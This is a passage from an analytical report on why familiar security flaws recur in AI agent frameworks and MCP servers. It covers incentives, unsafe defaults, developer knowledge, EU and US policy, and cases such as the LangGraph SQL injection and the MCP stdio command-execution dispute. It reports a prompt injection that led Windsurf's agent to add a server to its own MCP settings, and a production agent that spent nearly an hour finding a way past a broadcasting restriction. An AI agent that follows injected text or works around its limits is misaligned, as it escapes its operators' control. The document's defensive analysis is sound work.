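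This comparison is much weaker evidence than it looks that buyers can't tell secure products from insecure ones, because most of the 4,982 issues are probably not real flaws. In the earlier sweep, TrendAI's researchers could confirm only about one in 25 of the findings they sampled, and the new study describes no further manual check. A large number of false alarms would hide a real difference between groups. If verified servers averaged 0.02 real flaws and unverified ones 0.04, and both averaged 0.5 false alarms, the totals would be 0.52 and 0.54 per server. Verification would look useless even though it had halved the number of real flaws.

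The study also doesn't adjust for size. A popular server is likely to offer more tools and so have more places for a flaw. If it has as many flaws as a less popular server, its code may have been written more carefully. "Verified" also means different things in different directories. Some inspect the code, some confirm who owns the project, and some look at stars and visitor numbers. There is no reason to expect proof of ownership to predict whether a server is vulnerable to SQL injection.

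So buyers shouldn't rely on these signals, but TrendAI hasn't shown that they contain no information. TrendAI's individual cases are better evidence of who is in the market. One anonymised provider sells software that connects databases to corporate finance, personnel and identity systems. TrendAI attributes 77 issues to seven of the provider's servers and says several had SQL injection flaws. Customers for this kind of product have security departments and pay for what they use, but that evidently did not keep the flaws out.

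A careful buyer could review the source code of an open-source server. But a proper review is expensive even when the server is free, and every other user would benefit from it without paying. The buyer therefore has little reason to review the code, much like the vendor before launch.

### Bounties, quiet fixes and release dates

If vendors underinvest in preventing flaws because they bear too little of the cost, their responses to reported flaws might show it. Those responses have been mixed. Apache and StarTree changed their database servers within about a month of hearing from Akamai, though StarTree's fix was partial. Google's fix to its framework was also partial, and Alibaba made no fix.

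The quick fixes show that the flaws were not very difficult to remedy, but they don't show why the flaws were there. A company that hadn't cared enough to look for a flaw would fix it quickly once a researcher found it, and so would a company whose developers hadn't recognised it. Cases where a vendor knew about a problem and left some or all of it in place are better evidence of weak incentives. Even these cases aren't conclusive, because the vendor may sincerely believe the behaviour is intended, as in the dispute over how MCP launches commands.

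Bounties, which are rewards for reporting a flaw, are cheap for a vendor because it pays only when an outsider finds something, whereas a review costs money even if it finds nothing. But the outsider usually starts looking after the product is on sale, so a vendor that relies on bounties leaves its customers at risk in the meantime. Buyers also learn nothing from a bounty if the vendor keeps quiet about the flaw, as Cloudflare did after paying for Check Point's two critical findings.

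A vendor can have a good reason not to publish a flaw. If it runs the service itself and has already fixed the flaw, customers have nothing to install. But people running their own copy of a framework need to know that an update matters. Silence also distorts comparisons between vendors, because a company that publishes every flaw looks worse than one that publishes none. As long as buyers read advisories this way, disclosing flaws will put vendors at a disadvantage, and the public record will continue to understate the problem.

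There is even less evidence that vendors rush agent products to release. TrendAI writes that MCP's growth has outpaced its safeguards, but its study counted code changes, not how long developers worked on a product before release. None of the other studies of agent products covered so far measured that time either. Anderson's claim about shipping on Tuesday is plausible in a market where new frameworks appear constantly, but for agent products it remains an inference from theory.

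### Volunteers, large firms and cheap remedies

Much of the software with these flaws has no vendor in the usual sense, because volunteers write MCP servers in their spare time and give them away. One developer in TrendAI's study had published popular servers with up to 1,000 stars, including one that passed input directly to a Python function that runs it as code. It is hard to blame commercial pressure for mistakes that people with nothing to sell also make.

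Defenders of the economic explanation can reply that it doesn't depend on profit. In the worked example, a volunteer bears almost none of the losses and the review would take several unpaid weekends, so volunteers have even less reason to check than companies do. The reply is sound, but it makes the explanation harder to test. If the explanation predicts flaws in both commercial products and hobby projects, finding them in both doesn't favour it over the others.

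Large firms are harder to explain this way. Anthropic's Git server, Microsoft's Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit all came from well-known companies, and IBM's tests of proprietary agents provide more examples. Akerlof expected brand names to protect buyers, because a customer who gets a bad product can avoid the brand in future. These firms also employ some of the best security engineers.

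Reputation gives a vendor a reason to prevent flaws only if customers hear about failures and can leave. Researchers reported many of these flaws privately, some never received a public identifier, and a company that has built its product on a framework can't replace it quickly. A free developer tool is also a tiny part of Microsoft's or Google's business. Concern for its reputation can eventually lead a large firm to improve security, as Microsoft's change of priorities in 2002 suggests, but probably only after its customers have suffered a good deal.

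Finding bugs one at a time also buys less safety than one might expect. Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each so obscure that a tester would need an average of a billion hours to find it. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours will find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find thousands, but probably not the one the attacker found. (Anderson puts the chance that the defender has found it at 10%, though his own inputs give 1%.) One remedy he suggests is a single fix that removes many bugs together, such as a new compiler that eliminates stack overflows. By this reasoning, a firm with excellent incentives could still ship old flaws if it put its budget into bug hunting and neglected structural fixes.

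The strongest objection is that a parameterised query takes no longer to write than a vulnerable one, so a vendor doesn't need much of an incentive to choose it, and something else must explain why developers don't. The best reply is that making sure a whole product contains no unsafe queries does take time, because somebody has to read the code, including code from other people, and the launch has to wait. That is true of a large product, but it is much less convincing for a small MCP server with five tools, where a competent reviewer could check every query in a morning. For these servers, habit, bad examples or ignorance seem more likely causes, and weak incentives mainly explain why no one went back to look for the flaws.

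### What European law changes

Two European laws now change vendors' incentives. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU. Its introduction identifies two main problems: products have widespread vulnerabilities and get inconsistent updates, and users lack the information to choose secure ones. Anderson and Akerlof described similar problems.

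The Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning to the EU's cybersecurity agency and a national response team within 24 hours. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. These deadlines don't apply to a flaw that a researcher reports before any attack.

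Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says most of the remaining duties begin on 11 December 2027. From then on, products must meet basic security requirements before they go on sale. Manufacturers must normally provide security support for at least five years, tell buyers when it will end, and have a policy for handling reports from outsiders. On 27 July 2026, the European Commission published non-binding guidance that, according to TechInformed (2026), has 67 examples, use cases and flowcharts to help companies work out what the Act covers.

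Requirements before sale could ease the race to launch, since competitors face them too, but much will depend on how compliance is checked. Manufacturers must assess their product or have someone do it for them, and Anderson's experience with an earlier scheme gives some reason to doubt that these assessments will be rigorous. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, vendors chose and paid their own evaluators, which encouraged them to look for the most lenient. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and thought the scheme had worked in none of them.

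Some agent products will also fall outside the Act. It covers an online service when a product needs that service to work, such as the servers behind an app on a customer's computer. A separate directive governs software that companies offer purely as a cloud service. The Act's requirements may therefore not apply to an agent that people use only through a website, though they would apply if the same agent came with a desktop program.

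The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats all software as a product, including AI systems and cloud services, and makes manufacturers pay compensation for damage caused by a defect, even if they weren't at fault. A court can find a product defective because of a security vulnerability. If a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage in question, the court must presume a defect unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Manufacturers can generally avoid liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time. That defence would be very hard to use for SQL injection, which has been publicly documented since 1998.

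The directive covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) traces that date to a late correction of the text. Each member state has to write the directive into national law by 9 December. Less than four months before that deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so.

The directive will probably have a modest effect on agent vendors, because it compensates only people, not companies. It covers only death and injury, damage to property that isn't purely for professional use, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't for professional use. If a path traversal flaw lets an agent destroy someone's family photographs, the owner may have a claim, but a company whose contracts leak through the same flaw has none under the directive. Privacy violations and purely financial losses don't count on their own, although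 people may have claims under other laws, such as data protection law. In the worked example, most of the $10 million would be business losses and leaked data, so the vendor's share would stay near 20%.

### Who answers for free software

Both laws largely exempt open-source software that its developers don't supply commercially. The European Commission says the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover software its makers don't earn money from, or people who contribute code to someone else's project. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that the July guidance confirms this. Organisations that give lasting support to open-source projects meant for commercial use, such as some foundations, have lighter duties. They must have a security policy and report exploited flaws, but the authorities can't fine them.

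Free software can still count as commercial, and so fall under the Act, when a company gives it away to make money from other services on the same platform. The Act could well cover a business that publishes a free agent framework and sells hosting for it, but it would not cover most individuals who write MCP servers.

The liability directive partly closes the gap by making whoever builds free software into a commercial product responsible for its flaws. If a company includes a volunteer's MCP server in its agent and a flaw in the server causes damage that the directive covers, the injured person can claim from the company but not from the volunteer. This is better than making unpaid developers liable, because the company can afford a review.

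But many people add MCP servers to their agents themselves. Under the directive, a manufacturer isn't responsible for another party's component merely because it makes the connection technically possible, or even because it recommends certain brands. So if a user connects a volunteer's server to a commercial agent whose maker only supported the protocol, it is quite possible that neither the volunteer nor the maker is liable. Much of the software in which researchers have found old flaws reaches its users this way.

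### The United States moves the other way

The US government had tried to use its buying power to improve security. Memorandum M-22-18 required software producers to state that they followed certain secure development practices before federal agencies could use their products. An order in the Federal Register (2025), from the last days of the Biden administration, went further by calling for contract terms that would make suppliers submit these statements in machine-readable form to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

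The Trump administration has reversed much of this. On 23 January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew M-22-18, though Mondaq notes that agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software. Agencies can choose whether to use the old form, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the administration promises to avoid "costly checklist[s]" and reduce the burden of compliance. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) considers this one of the clearest departures from the 2023 strategy, which had asked for new cybersecurity laws.

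CISA's Secure by Design campaign, which urged software companies to take more responsibility for their customers' security, has also lost momentum. Its leaders left the government early in the new administration, and Cybersecurity Dive describes its future as uncertain. The campaign's pledge was voluntary, so a company that signed but did nothing risked some embarrassment but no penalty.

### What data would show an effect

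The European rules make it possible to test the economic explanation because they change incentives for only some developers. Researchers could compare commercial agent products covered by the Cyber Resilience Act with exempt non-commercial open-source projects of similar age, size and purpose, running the same tests on both groups now and after December 2027. If incentives are a major cause, flaws should decline more in the commercial group. If both groups improve equally, better tools or better-informed developers would be a more likely reason.

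The researchers would have to count flaws by testing the software themselves, because new reporting duties can increase the number of publicly reported flaws even while products are getting safer. They would also want to know when work on each product began, to see whether teams that launched sooner after starting left more flaws.

Vendors' internal records would be more revealing than any of this. If a company's bug tracker lists an SQL injection flaw a month before launch and a manager marks it "fix later", the company knew about the flaw and chose to keep the release date rather than fix it first. If the flaw isn't in the records, perhaps no one recognised it. Outsiders almost never see such records, but the liability directive lets a court order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case. The first few lawsuits over agent products could therefore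 settle whether those products' vendors knew about the flaws.

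## The case that unsafe defaults reproduce the flaws

A parameterised query takes no longer to write than a vulnerable one, so weak incentives can't be the whole reason developers keep writing vulnerable queries. Another reason may be that the two look equally good to the developer, since the database library accepts both and both return the right customer in a test. On this view the library's design is at fault, because when the easy way to write something is unsafe, some developers will write it that way, however skilled they are.

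### Kern's argument

*Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024), by Google security engineer Christoph Kern, attributes the rate of common flaws mainly to the languages, libraries and tools that developers work with. In one of its examples, a developer fixes a memory leak in a large C++ program by adding a line that frees some memory. Code elsewhere, which the developer may not know exists, still uses that memory, so the program now has a use-after-free bug in a part that nobody touched. The standard rule never to access freed memory would not have helped, because the developer thought they were following it.

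Rough arithmetic shows why care isn't enough. Suppose a program has 1,000 places where a slip would create a vulnerability, and its developers get each one right 99.9% of the time. The chance of at least one vulnerability is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A small MCP server with ten such places would have only a 1% chance, so the argument is weaker for any single small project. But 10,000 such servers would still have about 100 vulnerabilities in total.

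In *Safe Coding*, Kern (2025) explains that a function running SQL can't tell trusted from untrusted text in the string it receives, and that this problem spreads to the functions that call it. If a function called `getWidgetsBy` pastes its argument into a query, everyone who calls it has to know to pass only trusted text, but neither its name nor its type indicates this.

Kern's remedy is to give trusted queries their own type, `TrustedSqlString`, and to make the database function accept nothing else. Developers can build a value of this type only from trusted pieces, such as text written in the program's source code. The type has no operation for adding an ordinary string, so a developer who tries to paste in a visitor's input gets an error before the program runs and has to send the input as a parameter instead. Kern thinks developers learn more from such an error than from a training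 course, because it appears when they need it and can point to the safe alternative. Google reports that this approach has nearly eliminated SQL injection and XSS from the code that uses it.

### The LangGraph injection

LangGraph is an agent framework from the makers of LangChain, with about 46.5 million downloads a month by Check Point's count. It saves an agent's state as a checkpoint after each step. An application can list old checkpoints and filter them by metadata, for example to find those where the key `user_id` has the value `alice`.

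Porat reproduces the code that turned such a filter into SQL for SQLite, a small database that many applications embed. In simplified form, it works like this:

```
for key, value in filter.items():
    conditions.append(f"json_extract(metadata, '$.{key}') = ?")
    parameters.append(value)
```

The code handles the value correctly. The question mark holds its place in the query, and the last line adds the value to a separate list of parameters. But Python replaces `{key}` with whatever the key contains, which puts the key straight into the query text. Because of this flaw, recorded as CVE-2025-67644, an apostrophe in the key causes the same trouble as the one in O'Brien.

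Putting a question mark where the key goes would not have worked. Inside quotation marks, the database treats a question mark as ordinary text, so it would have looked for a field whose name is a question mark. A key also resembles a column name, which can't be a parameter at all. But `json_extract` takes the whole path to the field as a string, and a string can be a parameter. One safe version therefore builds the path first and sends it separately:

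```
for key, value in filter.items():
    if not re.fullmatch(r"[A-Za-z0-9_]+", key):
        raise ValueError("unsupported filter key")
    conditions.append("json_extract(metadata, ?) = ?")
    parameters.extend(["$." + key, value])
```

Sending the path as a parameter is enough to stop the SQL injection. The check on the key prevents a smaller problem, where punctuation in a key could make the path lead to a different field.

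Whoever wrote the original lines knew about parameters, because they used one for the value. That fits Kern's claim that developers who understand a flaw still produce it. A `TrustedSqlString` would have rejected the key, because the key didn't come from LangGraph's own source code.

The author may instead have thought that only the application's developer would choose the keys. Even then, the tool was part of the problem. LangGraph applications call `get_state_history()`, which passes the filter to a second function, which passes it to the one that builds the query. As with `getWidgetsBy`, all three were safe only with trusted keys, but application developers couldn't see that condition in the first function's declaration.

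The programming language also matters. Check Point's researchers also found places where LangGraph pasted values declared as integers, such as the maximum number of results, into its queries. Python doesn't enforce such declarations when a program runs, so text could have taken their place. Kern's method works best in languages like Go and Java, where a program with type errors won't compile. A Python team would have to run a separate type checker and treat its warnings as errors.

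### How the deserialization flaw raised the harm

On its own, the injection let an attacker change which rows the query returned, and even make it return made-up rows. LangGraph then rebuilt Python objects from the bytes of each row's saved state, so the attacker could choose those bytes.

LangGraph had already disabled by default pickle, the Python format best known for running code when it loads stored objects. For most checkpoints, it used MessagePack, a compact format that normally holds only data. But MessagePack lets developers add extensions, and LangGraph had added one to store custom Python objects. To rebuild an object, the extension read a function name and an argument from the stored bytes, then called the function with that argument. It didn't limit this to functions that build objects, so an attacker could make it call one that runs commands on the server.

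LangGraph's developers adopted the safe default for pickle but then recreated much of pickle's danger in another format. A safer extension would rebuild only types on a fixed list.

An attacker who ran commands on such a server could steal the agent's keys for paid models, its full conversation history and any customer records it handled, and could try to reach other systems on the internal network. Check Point adds that self-hosted LangGraph has no built-in authentication, which is another unsafe default.

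The attack worked, though, only if the team ran LangGraph on its own servers with SQLite or Redis storage and the application let users supply the filter, including its keys. LangChain's hosted service uses PostgreSQL and was not vulnerable. Check Point doesn't estimate how many applications met these conditions, and the download count is a poor guide because a single team can download a package thousands of times.

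LangChain fixed the SQLite injection three weeks after Check Point reported it in November 2025. It did not fix a similar injection in the Redis version until February 2026, or the deserialization flaw until March. Porat writes that the first fix broke the exploit chain, which probably made the deserialization fix less urgent.

### The dispute over how MCP starts local servers

LangChain accepted that its code was wrong. In a dispute over MCP, the maker of the tool says that it works as intended.

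Many MCP servers run on the same machine as the agent product. The product starts the server as a separate program and exchanges messages with it through the program's standard input and output, an arrangement known as stdio. A developer who uses Anthropic's software development kit (SDK) writes something like this:

```
server_params = StdioServerParameters(command="python", args=["myapp.py"])
```

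The SDK runs the command before checking whether it started an MCP server. If it didn't, the developer gets an error message, but the command has already run. This is harmless when the developer wrote the command, but if a stranger can supply it, the product has a remote code execution flaw.

In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that many products had allowed this. Its *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* says the company's researchers ran commands on six live platforms and lists ten products with CVE numbers. One of the six was Letta, a platform for building agents with memory. According to OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, Letta's interface offered logged-in users only network connections to MCP servers, but the code behind it also accepted stdio. The researchers could therefore send a command that Letta ran on its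 production servers.

The "150M+" in the first report's title is probably the sum of three packages' downloads. A flyingpenguin post about the findings, *Ox Security Report*, gives 73 million for Anthropic's Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, which add up to 152 million. Since LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the SDK, one installation may count twice. More importantly, a product that only launches commands its developers wrote isn't vulnerable, however often people download it.

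OX proposed four changes:

- The SDK would start only servers described in a manifest, a file that states in advance what to run.
- It would block high-risk programs by default.
- Developers who build commands from changing input would have to set a flag marking the call as dangerous.
- Marketplaces would list only servers with a manifest signed by a developer whose identity they had verified.

OX says Anthropic declined to change the design and called the behaviour expected. flyingpenguin quotes the company's reply from OX's full report: "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". LangChain, whose MCP adapter passes commands to the SDK, answered that validating input is the application author's job. Cursor, which makes a code editor with an AI agent, said that users have to approve a change to its MCP settings.

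### Who should check the command

Anthropic's reply has merit. A server that communicates through stdio isn't open to the network, whereas one that listens for web requests can be. The Model Context Protocol project's guidance recommends stdio to developers building local servers because only the program that started the server can then access it. The SDK also has to run some command to start the server. The application can determine whether a developer, a user or an attacker wrote that command, while the SDK receives only a string.

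The best case against OX is Hirschberg's *If "stdio" is a Vulnerability, So Is "git clone"* (2026). Hirschberg, the technology chief of ARMO, another security company, lists many developer tools that run commands from configuration files. Jupyter, which data scientists use to run code in notebooks, has started programs from such files since about 2015. The code editor VS Code can run a command from a project's container settings as soon as someone opens the folder. Git automatically runs scripts called hooks, and nobody calls them a vulnerability, though a 2024 bug that let a malicious repository add its own hook did count as one.

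Hirschberg compares the tools by how well each one checks that a person approved the command. direnv, which loads settings for a project folder, requires approval again whenever the file changes. Claude Desktop and Cursor require approval once for each MCP server, which puts them in the middle of the list. The VS Code container settings involve no check.

Hirschberg also concedes the point that helps OX most, which is that all these tools assume a person has looked at the file, but a coding agent can now write it. In OX's attack on Windsurf, another AI code editor, a prompt injection got the agent to add a server to its own MCP settings, and the command ran with no further action from the user.

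OX's best argument is that fixing the SDK would take less work than fixing each product separately. Of the ten products OX listed, it marked three as patched, one as carrying a warning and six only as reported. A change in the SDK would have reached all the products that use it as they updated. Developers who try to protect their own products can also fail. Flowise, a tool for building agents, allowed only certain commands and removed special characters, but OX still got past the filter in one step.

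The Flowise case is also evidence against one of OX's proposals. Many ordinary developer programs exist to run other programs, so a list of forbidden or permitted program names gives little protection, whether Flowise or Anthropic maintains it. A manifest that fixes the whole command, including its arguments, would be much stronger. For hosted products, OX similarly suggests that the developer write the possible commands in advance and the user only pick one.

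Of the proposals, the flag would take the least work. It resembles Rust's `unsafe` keyword, which marks where a programmer has turned off the language's checks. But it would be easy to get wrong. Python can't tell at run time whether a string was written in the source code or came from a user, so an SDK might have to require the flag for every launch, and developers would then copy it without thinking. OX's own sample code sets the flag on a fixed command that poses no danger.

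Both sides are partly right. Application developers have to decide which commands to trust, because only they know where the commands come from. But the SDK could make that decision harder to miss, for instance by having one function for fixed commands and another, with a more alarming name, for everything else. Desktop products that let people add any server would use the second function and lose no functionality. A hosted platform would rarely need it, and a reviewer could find any calls to it with a simple search.

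The US National Security Agency takes a position between the two. In its May 2026 guidance document, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the agency says that MCP came out with a "flexible and underspecified design", much like early web protocols. The agency wants clearer specifications from the protocol's designers and more rigorous work from the people who build on it.

### What has changed since

flyingpenguin reports one change after OX first contacted Anthropic in January: a note in a security document that developers should use stdio adapters with caution. The blog's author sells nothing to Anthropic's customers directly but does promote his own open-source gateway as a safer alternative, so he has a stake in the criticism.

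The MCP project's documentation does require products that install local servers with one click to show the user the exact command, warn that it is dangerous and wait for approval. Model Context Protocol's *mcp client security requirements for local server*, a proposal for such rules, says they are needed because products were running commands that users never saw. It also warns that people get used to approving anything labelled as an MCP server, which makes an approval box less effective. The rules do little to protect a product like Letta, where the attacker supplies the command and would approve it.

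In July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* still described the same design. It says that a malicious server can run any code once a product has started it, and that stdio "is not a sandbox", meaning it doesn't isolate the server from the rest of the machine. These statements concern attacks between servers and products, and don't settle who should check a command from an untrusted user.

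According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the protocol's revision of 28 July mainly removed sessions and the opening exchange of messages, so that servers no longer have to remember earlier requests. The project announced that this would break existing software. It was evidently willing to make developers rewrite code for easier hosting, so compatibility alone is not a convincing reason to leave the launcher as it is.

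### Examples that people copy

Developers learn a new protocol from its examples, so an unsafe example works much like an unsafe default. Anthropic published reference servers for MCP, and in 2025 researchers found flaws in at least two of them. The Git server was missing a path check, and the SQLite server had an SQL injection flaw.

Anthropic's *Security Policy* describes these servers as educational examples, "not as production-ready solutions", and offers no bounties for flaws in them. That is fair warning to anyone who reads it, but the policy is in a separate file, and developers who copy a useful function into a new project don't copy the policy with it. Correctness also matters more in educational examples than in most code, because their purpose is to show people how to write their own.

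It is hard to say how many flaws have spread this way. TrendAI suspected copying but didn't trace particular lines of code from one project to another. The NSA adds that many popular MCP servers, including some that handle files and databases, are no longer maintained. Even if someone fixes the original, each copy stays vulnerable until its owner notices and applies the fix.

Copying code is worse in one respect than depending on a shared library, because a copied function gets no updates. LangChain's adapter passes commands to Anthropic's SDK unchanged, so it inherits the SDK's behaviour, but it would also inherit any improvement to the SDK.

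### Langflow's repeated flaws

Langflow is an open-source tool, now owned by IBM, for building agents by connecting blocks on a screen. It is meant to let users run code, and its designers expected people to run it on their own computers. Both choices make sense, but together they became dangerous when people put Langflow on the internet.

One early flaw, CVE-2025-3248, was in a feature that checked whether a user's Python code was valid. Checking the code could also run parts of it, and the feature didn't require a login. The 2025 fix added a login requirement, so strangers could no longer use the feature directly, but it could still run code for anyone logged in.

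Langflow let users enter the command for a local MCP server and passed it to Anthropic's SDK. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* says that Langflow had no list of permitted commands and that anyone could get a login token from a public address on the server. OX lists every version as affected and found 915 Langflow servers exposed to the internet. It reported the flaw in January 2026 and says the maintainers did not acknowledge the report until 18 March.

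A login requirement protects very little if the product logs users in automatically. Automatic login is harmless for one person on a laptop, but it is easy to forget to turn off when moving the program to a public server. Langflow's 2025 fix closed one entry point but kept both the automatic login and the ability to run code with the server's own privileges. A structural fix would have made Langflow refuse connections from other machines until someone set a password, and run users' code in a sandbox.

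When hundreds of people make the same mistake with the same product, changing the product is more useful than blaming each of them. People who put a local tool on the internet still bear some responsibility, and some of the 915 owners presumably knew what they were doing.

### Whether agents can afford safe defaults

The main objection to this argument is that agents are useful because they can do powerful things. A typical web form never needs to run commands, so a framework can remove that ability without anyone missing it, but a coding agent needs it to test its own work. If every risky action requires a flag, a manifest or somebody's approval, developers will choose a framework that requires less, and users will start clicking "allow" without reading the prompts.

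Every program that uses a database has to run SQL somewhere. Kern's method puts risky operations like this one inside a small module that experts have reviewed, and gives other developers an interface that is safe however they use it. A team at Google that needs the raw operation can ask the experts for an exception. Similarly, Rust's standard library uses unsafe code internally so that most programmers never have to write any.

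The equivalent for an agent's shell tool is a sandbox, where the agent can run any command but the commands can reach only the project's files and perhaps a few network addresses. A sandbox limits the agent much less than removing the shell would, though the agent sometimes needs a file or service outside it, and somebody has to set up the exception.

Many safe defaults remove even less functionality. LangGraph's users lost nothing useful when the filter stopped accepting SQL in its keys. Letta had already left stdio out of its interface, so rejecting stdio on the server would not have removed a feature it offered. An editor's agent rarely needs to change the file that controls which programs start automatically, and the editor could ask the user when it does. In each case, the dangerous ability was a side effect of the implementation.

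A harder problem is that Google can enforce its rules, but the makers of agent products mostly can't. A small team at Google maintains the safe libraries for thousands of developers, and the company's build tools reject code that bypasses them. Nobody has that kind of control over volunteers who publish MCP servers. The closest equivalent is the maintainers of the SDKs and the most popular frameworks. They can't stop anyone from writing unsafe code, but they decide what the first example looks like, which functions have names that sound safe, and what the default settings are.

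## The case that developers do not recognise the flaws

An unsafe default leads to a flaw only when the developer doesn't notice that it is unsafe. On this view, old flaws keep appearing because the people who write agent products don't recognise them. Some developers may never have learned about SQL injection or path traversal. Others may know about them but not think of them while trying to get a feature to work. Others may be careful with anything a user types but pass on a language model's output unchecked because they don't see it as outside input.

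Better courses would help developers who never learned about a flaw, while those who know about it but aren't looking for it need a reminder at the right moment. Researchers have run good experiments on what developers know and notice, but they have much less evidence on how developers treat model output.

### What textbooks teach

A student could take a database course at a leading university without reading about SQL injection. In *');DROP TABLE textbooks;--*, Taylor and Sakharkar (2019) examined the seven textbooks used in database courses at the top fifty US computer science departments. Five of the seven never mention SQL injection, although three of those five have a chapter on security. The five include the most widely used book, a 2002 text on the reading lists of sixteen universities.

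The books' code was better than their explanations. Of 745 SQL examples, 59 included input from a user, and 55 of those used parameters. In one of the four unsafe examples, the book puts the contents of a web form straight into a query and presents this as the correct method. Another book prints unsafe and safe versions in the same figure but doesn't warn against the unsafe one until two pages later, so a student looking for code to copy could easily take the wrong one.

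Students were therefore more likely to see the safe form than to learn why it is safe. Someone who has learned parameters only as syntax may not know what to do when part of a query can't be replaced by a question mark. This may explain the LangGraph flaw, where the developer used a parameter for the value but not for the key.

Textbooks are an imperfect guide to what developers know, because lecturers can add what a book omits and many programmers learn from tutorials or colleagues.

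### Noticing a flaw in someone else's code

Most working developers seem to recognise SQL injection when they see it. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review a change to a Java program. Of these, 105 had at least three years' professional experience. The researchers didn't mention security. Eighty reviewers, chosen at random, got a version with an SQL injection flaw, and the other 66 got one that accepted a number without checking its range, so someone could gain by entering a negative number. Afterwards the researchers told everyone the code had a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again.

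| | SQL injection | Unchecked number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found it without a hint | 52 | 14 |
| Found it after the warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found it | 15 | 45 |
| Total reviewers | 80 | 66 |

Without a hint, 65% of reviewers saw the SQL injection and 21% saw the unchecked number. (Braz and colleagues write that reviewers were seven times more likely to find the SQL injection, but seven is a ratio of odds. The ratio of the two percentages is about three.)

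Fifteen reviewers missed the SQL injection even after a warning that there was something to find, and they most often cited a lack of knowledge or experience. Another thirteen found it only after the warning, and they most often said they had needed a reminder to think about security. Inattention therefore accounts for nearly as many of the initial misses as ignorance does. The split is rough because people sometimes spot a flaw on a second look without being warned, and the experiment had no group that looked twice without a warning.

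The warning helped only 7 of the 52 reviewers who had missed the unchecked number. That flaw has no famous attack for reviewers to remember. Path traversal and SSRF are probably also less familiar than SQL injection, so a general reminder to "think about security" may do less to prevent them.

### Writing code with and without a reminder

People may pay even less attention to security when they are writing code. For *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues paid 20 computer science students to spend up to a day building the registration feature of a social network. A site should never store passwords as plain text. It should combine each one with a random value, called a salt, run the result through a function that is practically impossible to reverse, and store the output, called a hash. The researchers told ten of the students to store passwords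 securely and told the other ten that the study was about how easy two Java frameworks were to use.

None of the ten students without the instruction protected the passwords at all. Of the ten who had it, seven tried to protect them and four met the researchers' standard for good practice. The groups were small, and the researchers designed the study mainly to learn from interviews, but a difference of seven to none is very unlikely to be due to chance.

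Knowledge mattered less than one might expect. One student, who gave themselves the highest rating for knowledge of secure password storage but didn't get the instruction, stored the passwords in plain text. The student with the lowest score for security expertise did get the instruction and wrote one of the four secure solutions, although the registration feature didn't work. In an earlier trial run, some students finished the task, read survey questions about password storage, and then went back to fix their code, so they evidently had the skill but hadn't thought to use it.

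Students in a role-playing exercise might assume that security is someone else's job, but the same researchers later got a similar result from freelance developers. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) reports that the freelancers ignored security unless prompted and had a wider range of misconceptions than the students. The paper's own study found that developers who stored passwords insecurely believed they were following best practice, which means that a reminder about security does little for them.

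### Trained teams that still misunderstood

Training and motivation don't solve the problem either. In *Understanding security mistakes developers make* (2020), Votipka, Fulton and colleagues studied a contest in which teams had just under two weeks to build a secure program, such as a protected log or a link between a bank and a cash machine. Teams earned points for correctness and speed, then lost points when rivals demonstrated vulnerabilities. Participants averaged 8.9 years of software development experience. Many had just completed 24 weeks of security courses, according to a shorter account of the research, *Build It, Break It, Fix It Contests* (2020).

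The researchers examined 94 projects and found 182 vulnerabilities. Misunderstandings of security concepts caused flaws in 78% of the projects. Several teams, for example, encrypted their data so that outsiders couldn't read it but did nothing to stop them from changing it. Only 21% of the projects had a simple mistake, where the team chose a valid approach but made a small programming error.

These tasks mainly tested cryptography and access control, which are much harder to understand than SQL injection, so the 78% is more relevant to decisions like how to confine an agent's shell tool, where an approach can look sensible and still fail. It doesn't show how often developers misunderstand parameterised queries.

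Developers can also misunderstand a flaw after someone has reported it. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* reports that 4 of 41 repaired vulnerabilities in MCP servers remained exploitable. In a server that converts web pages to text, the original code checked only that the address wasn't empty, which allowed SSRF. A patch blocked internal addresses, but a user pointed out that attackers could still bypass the check.

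### What people who build agents say

Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents and surveyed 80. Fifteen of the 20 worked at large technology companies. One interviewee said that everyone knows the agents are dangerous, but "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". Another described an agent in production that spent nearly an hour finding a way past a restriction on broadcasting messages. In the survey, 81% thought it effective to enforce the most important limits outside the prompt, for instance by intercepting tool calls or running the agent in a sandbox.

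The developer who spoke of running with eyes closed knew about the danger and accepted it to move faster, which supports the economic explanation more than this one. But a developer can know that agents misbehave and still not notice that a tool opens whatever file path it receives. Lyu and colleagues didn't test whether developers notice flaws like this.

The interviews give a reason to expect gaps in knowledge. Twelve of the 20 interviewees were applied scientists, and several people described taking on work that specialists used to do. One trained the models and wrote both the front end and the back end. A machine-learning researcher who takes over a web developer's job may not know what web developers have learned about injection since 1998.

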